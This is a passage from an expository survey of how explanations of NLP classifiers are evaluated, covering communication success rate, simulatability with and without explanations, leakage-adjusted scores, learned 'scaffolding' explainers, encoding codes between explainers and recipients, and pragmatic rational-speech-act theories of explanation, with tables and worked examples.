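The figures below are CSRs in percent for explainers of the same softmax classifier. In AgNews, the classifier sorts news articles into world and business news. Yelp consists of reviews with five possible ratings. In SNLI, the classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man sits at a table in a room" contradicts "A woman sits". The SNLI recipient sees the whole hypothesis and a message of four words from the premise. For the other datasets, the recipient sees only ten words.

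| Explainer | IMDB | AgNews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 67.3 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
| Gradient | 86.3 | 96.5 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
| Erasure | 92.2 | 97.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Softmax attention | 93.1 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 78.7 |

Among the three real explainers, attention ranks first and gradient last on every dataset, but how much they improve on random words varies a lot. On IMDB, attention removes 79% of the errors that the recipient makes with random words, but on SNLI it removes only 12%. On AgNews, ten random words already let the recipient recover 92.4% of the decisions, presumably because almost any handful of words shows whether an article is about business.

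On SNLI, a recipient that sees no premise words already reaches about 74%, since the hypotheses in this dataset often reveal the answer. The explanations added less than five points to reach 78.7, so a reader who saw only that score might overestimate how much they helped.

The good result for erasure is weak evidence about Li and colleagues' method, because Treviso and Martins' version uses attention to choose the words. It removes the word with the most attention, reruns the classifier to get new attention weights, and repeats. Its messages on IMDB had an average overlap of 0.85 with those of softmax attention, so it is not surprising that the two scored about the same. The gradient messages had an overlap of only 0.35 with the attention messages.

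Treviso and Martins suggest that gradient does worse than attention because attention directly influences the decision, whereas an explainer computes gradients afterwards. Another possible reason is that their gradient explainer multiplies each word's gradient by the numbers that represent the word inside the model and then discards the sign, so it selects words that count strongly against the decision as readily as words that support it. For the Mardi Gras documentary, which the softmax classifier also called positive, the gradient message was "hurt", "horrible", "a", "excellent" and "couldn", and the recipient guessed negative. "Horrible" described the pay of the workers who make the beads. If the classifier was sensitive to that word, the message was faithful but still misled the recipient. The discarded sign can't be the whole explanation, because attention weights don't show direction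 either, but a low CSR doesn't prove that an explainer has misidentified the important words.

The advantage of attention was larger in translation from English to German. The decision here was the next German word, out of a vocabulary of about 134,000, and the recipient saw the translation so far plus a few words of the English sentence. With no English words, the recipient guessed the translation system's choice 22% of the time. One word chosen by attention raised this to 63%, and one chosen by gradient raised it to only 35%. This is probably the paper's best evidence that a very short message can carry a lot of information about a decision, because the recipient usually guessed wrong without it.

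### Why longer messages can do worse

On IMDB and SNLI, the CSR rose as the messages got longer, then fell again. An empty message contains no information about the classifier, and neither does one containing every word of the input, because the explainer has not selected anything. Given the whole input, the recipient is just a linear model classifying the text on its own, and it disagrees with the network wherever adding up word weights gives a different answer.

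For the review of *Nothing*, for example, the recipient saw the words "funniest", "worth", "great", "catchy" and "wrong", and correctly guessed that the classifier had called the review positive. Sparsemax had selected twelve words, and the other seven included "ruining" and "pointless", which the reviewer had used about other films. The recipient who saw all twelve guessed negative. Shorter messages also scored higher on average over the test sets. With 1.5-entmax on SNLI, the four words with the most attention gave a CSR of 80.2, and the full selection of about thirteen words gave 77.3. On IMDB, the scores were 93.3 for ten words and 92.6 for about twenty-eight.

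Treviso and Martins take this as a sign that shorter explanations might be preferable. They connect it with research finding that people usually explain things to each other by selecting a few causes instead of listing them all. They may well be right, but the fall in CSR is weak evidence for their view, because it depends on a recipient that can't make good use of the extra words. A recipient as capable as the classifier, given the full text and enough examples, could learn to copy the classifier's decisions without any explanation. The best length also depends on the explainer. In the translation experiment, softmax attention did slightly worse with five words than with three, while gradient was still improving.

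### Why scores for different classifiers don't compare

A CSR measures agreement with one classifier, and some classifiers are easier to agree with than others. If a lender's model approves every application, for example, any message will produce a CSR of 100% once the recipient learns to answer "approved".

The paper's own results include less extreme cases. On Yelp, one of the rationalizers had a CSR of 84.9, against 81.0 for softmax attention, with messages of about the same length. But the rationalizer is also a different and less accurate classifier (70.1% against 75.8%), and its recipient was less accurate too (66.9% against 70.2%). The higher CSR may simply mean that a weaker classifier is easier for a weak recipient to imitate. Treviso and Martins therefore compare CSRs only between explainers of the same classifier. This makes it hard to say whether an embedded explainer communicates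 better than a filter, since changing the embedded explainer means changing the classifier.

### Training the explainer and the recipient together

So far, each explainer has followed a fixed procedure, and only the recipient has learned anything. If CSR is the goal, why not train an explainer to achieve it? Treviso and Martins do this by training an explainer with parameters $\theta$ and a recipient with parameters $\phi$ to minimise

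$$\mathcal{L}_\Omega(\phi, \theta) = -\log p_\phi(\hat{y} \mid m) + \lambda\, \lVert \tilde{h}(E_\theta) - h \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. It is small when the recipient, having seen the message, gives a high probability to the classifier's decision. The loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The target is the classifier's decision even where the true label differs. The second term is meant to encourage faithfulness. The explainer predicts the classifier's internal representation of the text, averaged over all the words, and the term penalizes the squared error. Treviso and Martins set $\lambda$ to 1, which gives the two terms equal weight. The classifier doesn't change during this training.

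The second term is a fairly loose constraint. An explainer can reproduce the classifier's average representation and still send words that had little to do with the decision, because the term does not refer to the choice of words.

The arbitrariness of signals now becomes a danger. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes a code in which the explainer sends a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a similar example, in which the explainer sends the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other, and calls the problem degeneration. Both codes are good conventions in Lewis's terms and would produce a CSR of 100%, but they are worthless as explanations.

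Such codes arise in practice. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined a method that trains a selector and a predictor together. The selector passed on a single pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit, and the predictor identified the digit correctly 96% of the time. The information came from the selector's choice of pixel. Jethani and colleagues also proved that one feature per input is enough for such a code if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes.

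*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reports a similar case with text, in which a system selected only a full stop as its reason for calling a beer review positive. Liu, Niu and colleagues chose that example for effect, but they also ran a more systematic test. A predictor trained on random snippets, each a tenth of a beer review, reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same snippets, so the snippets contained very little sentiment. The first predictor's high accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, which suggests that much of it came from memorisation. Even so, a recipient that learns from an explainer's messages can evidently pick up patterns that mean nothing to anyone else.

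To guard against codes, Treviso and Martins bar the explainer from sending any of 127 very common English words, such as "the". They also limit how often it receives the classifier's decision during training, down to 20% of the time by the end. Banning common words removes some of the easiest codes, but an explainer could still use "film" for one class and "movie" for the other. Restricting access to the decision is more effective but awkward, because an explainer needs the decision both to send a code and to pick the words that support it.

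Treviso and Martins varied the restriction and used entropy to measure how diverse the explainer's words were. Entropy is low when the same few words keep recurring.

| How often the explainer sees the decision | IMDB: CSR | IMDB: entropy | SNLI: CSR | SNLI: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.0 | 6.2 | 80.7 | 9.8 |
| 20% of the time | 98.5 | 6.1 | 93.4 | 9.8 |
| 50% of the time | 99.7 | 5.6 | 95.8 | 9.5 |
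| Always | 99.9 | 3.7 | 97.5 | 9.0 |

With full access on IMDB, the CSR is almost perfect, but the entropy of 3.7 is equivalent to choosing among only about 13 equally common words (if the figures are in bits). Softmax attention has an entropy of 9.4, which is equivalent to choosing among over 600. Treviso and Martins acknowledge that CSR doesn't capture the quality of an explanation, and they chose 20% as a compromise.

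Entropy is a much weaker warning sign on SNLI. Letting the explainer see the decision a fifth of the time raised the CSR by almost 13 points, and the words remained just as varied. The explainer may have become better at finding relevant words, or it may have developed a code that uses many different words. The second looks more likely, because people who received such messages recovered far fewer decisions than the machine recipient did. One example also hints at this. For the man at the table and the hypothesis "A woman sits", the jointly trained explainer sent the single word "man", and its recipient correctly guessed "contradiction". Human annotators had marked the same word, but a recipient trained on human highlights guessed from "man" that the premise implied the hypothesis.

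*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* proposes a different safeguard, a form of comprehensiveness that checks whether the words the explainer left out can still predict the class. If the explainer sends only a comma, the remaining text still contains all the real evidence, so the check exposes the code. Treviso and Martins accept that this could prevent trivial codes but object that it leads to longer explanations, which take the recipient more work to understand.

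Jethani and colleagues offer a solution that doesn't lengthen the message. They evaluate selections with a separate model that has learned to predict the class from randomly chosen parts of the input. This model isn't trained on the explainer's selections, so it can't learn a private code from them. A single pixel whose position identifies a digit only through such a code would fail this test. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (2025) uses no trained recipient and instead improves explanations using a listener's choices between pairs of them. This makes a private code less likely, provided the listener prefers an explanation that helps over one that only sounds better.

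## The view that an explanation should teach its recipient

Suppose an explainer marks the first word of a film review whenever the classifier calls the review negative, and the second word whenever it calls the review positive. Like the code of commas and full stops, this would produce a communication success rate (CSR) of 100% without explaining anything. If recipients can see the explanation during the test, they may just be reading the classifier's answer from it.

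In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) have the recipient study examples with explanations, then predict the model's decisions on new inputs without explanations. On this view, a good explanation teaches the recipient something that is still useful when the explanation is no longer available.

### Why codes are hard to catch

Many codes don't look like codes, which complicates the simpler approach of detecting and discarding them. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, imagine an explainer for a model that tells pneumonia from a cold. It shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour otherwise. Neither is relevant to the disease, but the explainer's choice between them reveals the diagnosis.

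Their definition separates what an explainer shows from the fact that it chose to show it. Let $v$ be the set of inputs the explainer selects, $a$ their values, and $E_v = 1$ the event that it selects exactly that set. The explanation encodes the label $y$ if, for some selections,

$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a).$$

A height of 180 cm provides no information about pneumonia, but a reader can infer a great deal from the fact that the explainer shows height.

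Another of their examples is much closer to an ordinary explanation. A reviewer writes that their day was terrible but the movie was not great. An explainer could recognise from "not great" that the review is negative, then highlight "terrible" because it is a stronger negative signal. The recipient would guess correctly but wrongly believe that the reviewer had called the movie terrible. A ban on highlighting punctuation or common words would not prevent this.

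The separate evaluator that Jethani and colleagues proposed, which learns from randomly chosen parts of the input, only partly protects against encoding. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible score on this test can't be encoding. But if explanations must be short, an encoding explanation can outscore a non-encoding one. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes codes that use nothing from the model except its predicted labels and still do well on the test. Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one, even if the non-encoding explainer just highlights the first word of every review.

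### Taking the explanation away

Pruthi and colleagues illustrate their alternative with graduate admissions. An applicant studies past applications and their outcomes to learn what a committee looks for. If the committee also explained each outcome, the applicant might get better at predicting its decisions on future applications. A remark that there were far too many applications would reveal that an application was rejected, but would not help the applicant predict the next decision.

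They call the explained model the teacher, $T$, and the recipient the student, $S$. One student learns from a set $\hat{D}$ of inputs paired with the teacher's decisions. Another learns from $\hat{E}$, which contains the same pairs plus explanations. Simulation accuracy, $A$, is the share of new inputs on which a student's prediction matches the teacher's decision, right or wrong. The value of the explanations is the difference

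$$A(f_{S,\hat{E}},\, f_T) - A(f_{S,\hat{D}},\, f_T).$$

The first-word code should not help at all here, because a new review has no marks to decode. Hase and Bansal ran a similar test with people, who each learned from only 16 or 32 examples. Pruthi and colleagues mostly use programs as students, which can learn from thousands.

A program needs some way to learn from highlights. One method, attention regularisation, penalises a student for attending to words other than the highlighted ones:

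$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\hat{y} \mid x) + \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_{\text{exp}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{student}}).$$

The first term is small when the student assigns a high probability to the teacher's decision $\hat{y}$. The second measures how far the student's attention, $\alpha_{\text{student}}$, is from a target, $\alpha_{\text{exp}}$, that is spread evenly over the highlighted words. If the explanation highlights "waste" and "time" in "what a waste of time", the target gives each of them a weight of 0.5. If the student gives each of the five words a weight of 0.2, the KL term is $\ln(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.92$. If it gives "waste" and "time" 0.4 each, the term falls to about 0.22.

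The other method, multitask learning, trains the student to predict both the decision and which words the explainer highlighted. A single network makes both predictions, so anything it learns about the highlights can influence how it classifies. This method works for students without an attention mechanism.

### What the students learned

Pruthi and colleagues first used the film reviews and human rationales collected by Zaidan and colleagues. The student was BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. The table gives its simulation accuracy in percent.

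| Training reviews | No rationales | Multitask learning | Attention regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 81.5 |
| 900 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| 1,200 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 |

With attention regularisation, adding rationales to 600 reviews helped about as much as adding another 600 reviews without them. Accuracy fell as the experimenters randomly deleted more of the highlights (its correlation with the amount deleted was −0.72), so the score responds to the quality of the explanations. However, the labels here came from people too, so the result shows that students can learn from good highlights, but not that any explainer produces them for a model.

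Pruthi and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on IMDB film reviews and compared seven explainers, each of which highlighted a tenth of the words. The explainers chose very different words. LIME shared only 11% to 16% of its choices with each other explainer, compared with the 10% expected from random highlighting. The table shows most of the explainers, plus random highlights and a code that marks the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and layer conductance does a related calculation inside the network. The BiLSTM is an older kind of network without attention.

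| Highlights | BERT student, 2,000 reviews, attention regularisation | BiLSTM student, 4,000 reviews, multitask learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| Random | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| Code | 88.3 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 92.6 | 77.1 |
| Gradient | 92.4 | 77.3 |
| Layer conductance | 93.5 | 79.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 95.2 | 78.1 |

The BERT results are good evidence for the method. The code made the student worse by directing its attention to the opening of each review, whereas attention highlights raised its accuracy by 2.6 points. The classifier was right about 93.5% of the time, so a student that labelled every review correctly would agree with it about 93.5% of the time. The student that learned from attention highlights agreed with it more often than that, so it had learned to predict some of the classifier's mistakes.

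The results for the BiLSTM student are less reassuring. Pruthi and colleagues report gains of up to 7 points from attention highlights, but random highlights gave 4.7 points and the code gave 6.3. They mark neither of the last two gains as statistically significant, though they do mark LIME's, which was slightly smaller than the code's. Perhaps the extra task of predicting highlights helped the student to train, whatever the highlights were. Predicting the code's highlights amounts to predicting the label a second time, so random highlights are the fairer comparison, and attention highlights gave only 2.3 points more.

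Across all the students, attention usually came first, followed by integrated gradients and layer conductance, while LIME and plain gradients did worst. Attention did well under multitask learning as well as under attention regularisation, which might be expected to favour it. Pruthi and colleagues measured the ranking's stability with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It averaged 0.52 over every pairing of students and learning methods, which is moderate agreement. They also report 0.95 across different settings of one student, but this is hard to reconcile with the ranks they print, where layer conductance comes first under one setting and ties with LIME under another.

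Their ranking agreed less well ($\tau$ of 0.39) with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the tests that delete words and measure how the model's confidence changes. LIME came first on both. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to LIME being fitted to altered texts much like the ones these tests use. They may be right, or LIME may correctly identify what drives individual decisions, but in a form that students can't generalise from.

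In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) also found that attention was among the most useful explainers, this time for students learning to translate. But this is only weak support, because the students kept the saliency maps during the test, and the maps were computed from the translation that the student had to produce.

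Which explanations look useful can depend on whether the recipient can still read them when tested. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three language models answer questions about a passage and explain their answers. Another language model then predicted the answer to a second question about the passage. Explanations that named the most influential sentence raised its share of exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points when it could read them while predicting. When a student trained on the explanations and then worked without them, only the models' step-by-step reasoning helped consistently.

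### Training an explainer to teach

If explanations are judged by student accuracy, an explainer can be trained to increase that accuracy. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) does this with two nested optimisation loops. The title comes from education, where scaffolding is temporary support a teacher gives a learner.

In the inner loop, a student with parameters $\theta$ learns to match the model's decisions and to make its own saliency map, $E_S$, resemble the explainer's map, $E_\phi$:

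$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(S_\theta(x), T(x)) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(E_S(x), E_\phi(x))\big].$$

In the outer loop, the explainer's parameters $\phi$ change so that the resulting student does better on other examples, without explanations:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{held out}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x), T(x))\big].$$

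Measuring the exact effect of each small change to the explainer would require training a student from start to finish, which would be far too slow. Fernandes and colleagues therefore update the student by one step, work out how a further trial step would depend on the explainer, adjust the explainer accordingly, and repeat with the same student. The model being explained does not change during this process.

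The film-review classifier has 48 attention heads, each of which produces its own attention weights. The explainer learns only how much each head should contribute to the saliency map, and because it uses sparsemax, most heads end up contributing nothing. It therefore has much less room for a private code than an explainer that can use any words.

The gains were large for film reviews and small for photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 categories. The figures are simulation accuracies in percent.

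| Data | Training examples | No explanations | Best fixed explainer | Learned explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 500 | 81.7 | 84.8 | 91.5 |
| Film reviews | 2,000 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| Photographs | 2,250 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| Photographs | 9,000 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 |

On a third task, predicting translation quality, the learned explainer did slightly better than the best fixed explainer when the student had 2,100 examples and slightly worse when it had 8,400. Learning the explainer seems to help most when the student has few examples and the fixed explainers are poor.

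Integrated gradients ranked near the top in Pruthi and colleagues' study but lowered accuracy here with 1,000 or 2,000 film reviews. Fernandes and colleagues suggest this could be because they passed on all the scores instead of only the highest ones. If so, the ranking depends on how the experimenter formats the explanations as well as on the explainer.

The learned explanations also looked more like human ones. On film reviews with human rationales, they matched the words people had marked better than any fixed explainer did, although training had used no rationales. For the photographs, three volunteers ranked four explanations by how closely each matched the way they would explain a similar decision, and the learned explainer came first. The volunteers were acquaintances of the experimenters, but they didn't know which explainer had produced each map. More importantly, they judged plausibility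 and never had to predict what the model would do, so the study gives no evidence that a person would learn more from these explanations.

### Correcting for leakage instead

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, let the recipient keep the explanation and try to correct the score for leakage. They study explanations written as sentences, where leakage is very hard to avoid. By their estimate, human explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They don't consider leakage a fault in itself. For instance, a model is asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and picks "exhaustion". Its explanation, that such runners are likely to be exhausted, gives away the choice but also makes a relevant point.

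Their recipient is a language model called a simulator, which they train to predict the explained model's output from the input, the explanation or both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can name the output from the explanation alone. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) measures how much the explanation helps within each group, then averages the two groups with equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1), \qquad \text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\big).$$

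Here $k_i$ is 1 if explanation $i$ leaks and 0 if it doesn't, and $n_k$ is the size of the group. $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i]$ is 1 if the simulator is right given the input and the explanation, and $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]$ is 1 if it is right given only the input.

Take 100 invented examples, of which 80 have leaking explanations:

| | Leaking (80) | Not leaking (20) |
|---|---|---|
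| Right from the input alone | 60 | 12 |
| Right from the input and explanation | 76 | 10 |
| Average effect | +0.20 | −0.10 |

Overall, the simulator gets 14 more answers right out of 100, so the explanations appear to help. LAS is only $(0.20 - 0.10)/2 = 0.05$, because the explanations that don't leak are misleading.

Hase and colleagues found something similar in practice. With one system's explanations, the simulator correctly predicted 93.7% of the outputs on SNLI, the premise-and-hypothesis dataset, yet the system's LAS was −15.8 points, mostly because its non-leaking explanations misled the simulator. Human explanations scored 4.3. The three lead researchers also took the simulator's place on 600 examples. Their classifications of which explanations leaked agreed fairly well with the program's (a correlation of 0.53), but their example-level LAS scores agreed much less (0.29).

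They also asked crowdworkers to rate the explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, and LAS did not correlate well with the ratings. Asking laypeople whether an explanation is good may therefore favor explanations that give away the answer, an effect LAS is designed to discount.

Pruthi and colleagues doubt that averaging solves the problem. If every explanation leaks, one group is empty and LAS is undefined. If all but one leak, that one example determines half the score. Within the leaking group, the score still includes any improvement that comes from the leak, though giving the group half the weight limits the effect.

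Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tested this by including explanations that give away the answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, LAS gave 0.024 to relevant facts supplied by people and 0.131 to sentences that merely combined the question with its answer. On multiple-choice questions, bare statements of the answer scored 0.506 and human explanations 0.365. Their own method finds the words that give away the answer, generates versions with those words changed, and trains an evaluator to ignore them. On the yes-or-no questions, it gave 0.115 to the facts, 0.119 to the same facts with the answer added, and 0.043 to the sentences that merely combined question and answer.

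Withholding the explanation removes the need to identify leaks, but it has not become standard. Sun, for example, still gives the simulator explanations for the unseen test items. Leaks also remain a problem when the recipient is a language model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that an "explanation" that only names the predicted class could beat every real explainer in that setting.

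### What a student can absorb

Pruthi and colleagues raise a difficult case for their own view, an explanation that lists all of the classifier's weights. Such an explanation would let a student copy the classifier and predict every decision perfectly. It would be complete in a sense, but useless to a layperson.

They reply that explanations should be limited to forms people can understand, such as highlighted words. They also use students whose design differs from the classifier's, so that copying the weights wouldn't work. Both steps block the trivial solution, but simulation accuracy doesn't determine which forms people can understand. It measures how much a particular student can learn from an explanation, and someone still has to judge whether a person could learn the same thing.

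Pruthi and colleagues accept that the score depends on the student, and recommend averaging over varied students, learning methods and amounts of training data so that one student's peculiarities are less likely to decide the ranking. But these students are all programs, and attention regularisation adjusts them in a way that has no close equivalent when a person reads a heatmap. Their own small trial with crowdworkers found no reliable benefit from the explanations. They therefore also recommend checking explanations with the intended users where possible.

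Explanations help less when the student has more training data. When the explained model answered questions about passages, explanations improved the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 examples and 2.9 points with 4,000, but did not improve it with 16,000. A student that sees enough decisions can learn the pattern without explanations. The score therefore measures how much an explanation speeds up learning, which matters most to someone who will see only a few of the model's decisions. A loan applicant may see only one, and may want to understand that decision more than to predict the next.

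## The view that an explanation must fit its listener

Suppose a lender's model turns down a loan application. The applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, while an auditor wants to know whether the model treats some groups worse than others. Saying that the applicant's income was too low may be just what the applicant needs but almost useless to the auditor. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists therefore think the quality of an explanation depends on what the listener already knows and wants to do. The communication success rate (CSR) and simulation accuracy use the same task for every recipient, naming or predicting the model's decisions, whereas on this view the task varies with the listener.

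### Philosophical background

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and holds that the context determines exactly what the question is. In his example, a guest asks why a tower casts such a long shadow over a terrace. The owner cites the tower's height, which he says he chose in memory of Marie Antoinette. A maid later says that he built the tower that high so that its shadow would cover the terrace where he had once declared his love. Her answer reverses the owner's explanation by using the shadow to explain the height.

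Other philosophers gave the audience a different role. Peter Achinstein started from the act of explaining. According to Potochnik's *Scientific Explanation* (2016), he held that the quality of an explanation depends on both the explainer and the audience. Peter Gärdenfors thought that people ask for explanations of facts that surprise them, and that an explanation is information that would have made the fact less surprising. Paul Grice, writing about conversation in general, argued that listeners work out what speakers mean by assuming that the speakers are being cooperative. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* gives an example with three friends, one with glasses and a hat, one with only glasses, and one with neither. "My friend with glasses" picks out the second, because a speaker who meant the first would have mentioned the hat.

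Nobody disputes that different people want different facts explained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the controversial claim is that what explains a given fact also depends on people's interests. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that without further constraints, van Fraassen's theory would allow anything to explain anything.

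### Five ways to get a tan

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) put these ideas into mathematical form and add the constraint that an explanation must cite causes. In their first example, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. Bob knows that she would be tanned if she had been in Rome while it was sunny there, or if something else, such as a tanning salon, had caused the tan. Five combinations of these three conditions are therefore compatible with her tan.

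Harding and colleagues don't specify the probabilities. Suppose that before seeing Alice, Bob thought there was a 1/2 chance that she had been in Rome, a 1/2 chance that it was sunny there and a 1/5 chance that she had visited a salon, all independent. The table shows what he believes after seeing her tan, and how her answer changes those beliefs depending on which of two kinds of listener he is.

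| In Rome | Sunny in Rome | Salon | Before her answer | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1/2 | 4/5 | 1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1/8 | 1/5 | 0 |

A literal listener takes the message $m$ at face value. He discards every situation $w$ in which it is false and rescales the rest:

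$$P_{L_0}(w \mid m) \propto \text{Prior}(w) \cdot \mathbb{1}[m \text{ is true in } w].$$

"Because I was in Rome" is true only if being in Rome helped to cause the tan, so Alice must have been there and it must have been sunny. That leaves two situations, with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Dividing each by their total, 5/8, gives 4/5 and 1/5. Bob has learned that it was sunny, which Alice never mentioned, and the chance that she went to a salon has fallen from 1/2 to 1/5. If he had known that it rained in Rome all week, her answer would have left no possible situations, which fits the intuition that it would be a bad explanation in that case.

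### What Alice should say

The speaker knows which situation is the real one and chooses her message by how it will affect a literal listener:

$$P_S(m \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,[\,U(m, w) - \text{Cost}(m)\,]\big).$$

$U(m, w)$ is the reward the listener can expect in the real situation, given what he will do after hearing $m$. The cost is the effort of producing and understanding the message, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the speaker picks the best message.

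Suppose Bob is looking for a tanning salon and might ask Alice to recommend one. Asking is worth 2 to him if she has been to one, and −1 if she hasn't, because the question is then awkward. Saying nothing is worth 0. If Alice says "because I was in Rome", a literal listener thinks there is a 1/5 chance that she has been to a salon. He expects asking to be worth 1/5 × 2 − 4/5 × 1 = −0.4, so he keeps quiet. If Alice had been to both sunny Rome and a salon, she would do better to mention the salon, because Bob would then ask and gain 2. If she always chooses the most useful message, she will mention Rome only when she hasn't been to a salon.

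A pragmatic listener takes this into account:

$$P_L(w \mid m) \propto \text{Prior}(w) \cdot P_S(m \mid w).$$

He concludes from "Rome" that Alice did not go to a salon, as the last column of the table shows. Models in which listeners and speakers reason about each other in this way are called rational speech act models.

Harding and colleagues define the goodness of an explanation as the listener's expected reward after hearing it minus his expected reward without it:

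$$\text{Goodness}(m, w) = \sum_a \pi_L(a \mid m)\,R(a, w) - \sum_a \pi_{\text{Prior}}(a)\,R(a, w).$$

Here $R(a, w)$ is the reward for action $a$ in the real situation, and each $\pi$ gives the probability that the listener takes that action. Without an explanation, Bob would have put the chance of a salon at 1/2 and expected asking to be worth 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. He would have asked and, if Alice had only been to Rome, lost 1. Because of her answer he doesn't ask, so the answer's goodness is 0 − (−1) = 1. The same answer might score 0 for a listener with no interest in salons, and an explanation that led to a worse choice would have a negative score.

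Speakers often don't know what the listener needs to decide. For such cases, Harding and colleagues propose a "manipulation game", in which the listener chooses one thing to change and wins if the change reverses the fact he asked about. The game closely resembles the counterfactual task as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, and it suits an applicant who wants a different decision next time.

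An explainer can also learn about the listener from the question. In the model in *Empathy in Explanation* (2025), the explainer uses the question to infer how the asker pictures the situation, and also considers whether an answer might cause regret. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps the listener act, as when someone gives directions to a person who can see only their immediate surroundings.

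### How relevance and brevity follow

Most theories include a list of virtues that a good explanation should have. Harding and colleagues try to derive the virtues from usefulness instead.

In one example, a thatched house has burned down during a drought. Bob also has a thatched roof and is deciding whether to replace it. He considers it equally likely that only thatch causes such fires, that only drought does, that both are needed, and that either is enough. In fact both are needed. Replacing the roof is worth 0. Keeping it is worth 1 if thatch plays no part in such fires and −1 if it does, so replacing it is the right choice. The table shows how likely a literal listener whose own $\beta$ is 1 is to do so.

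| What Alice says | Possibilities left | Chance that Bob replaces the roof |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 62% |
| "Because of the drought" | 3 | 58% |
| "Because of the thatched roof" | 3 | 73% |
| "Because of both" | 1 | 73% |

The drought and the roof are equally informative, since each rules out one possibility, but only the roof helps Bob decide. Mentioning just the drought is slightly worse than saying nothing, even though the drought is real. Mentioning both is no more useful than mentioning the roof alone, so if the longer message takes more effort, Alice should leave the drought out. These differences depend on Bob sometimes choosing badly. If he always took the better option, he would replace the roof in all four cases.

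The account derives relevance more convincingly than brevity, because it already includes a penalty for messages that take more effort. It does add a way to tell when extra length is worthwhile. If two roommates both drank Bob's milk and he wants to confront whoever did it, Alice should name both unless the extra words take a great deal of effort.

The account also allows for explanations that cite something the listener already knew. Bob knows that Charlie is cross with him for being late, and wonders if Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. If Alice tells him that Charlie is cross "because you were late", this suggests that the birthday isn't the problem, since she would otherwise have mentioned it. Similarly, an applicant who hears only that their income was too low may infer that nothing else counted against them. An explainer that lists just the top factor could easily mislead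 people this way.

### Why an explanation must cite a cause

An explanation must do more than be useful and reduce surprise. Harding and colleagues use the old example of a man who takes birth-control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Someone who knows that the pills prevent pregnancy, but not that men can't become pregnant, would be less surprised after hearing about the pills. That satisfies Gärdenfors's condition, yet the pills had nothing to do with the outcome. The account avoids this problem by treating "because" as a claim about causes. For the same reason, a comma that signals a negative review doesn't explain a classifier's decision if the classifier ignored it.

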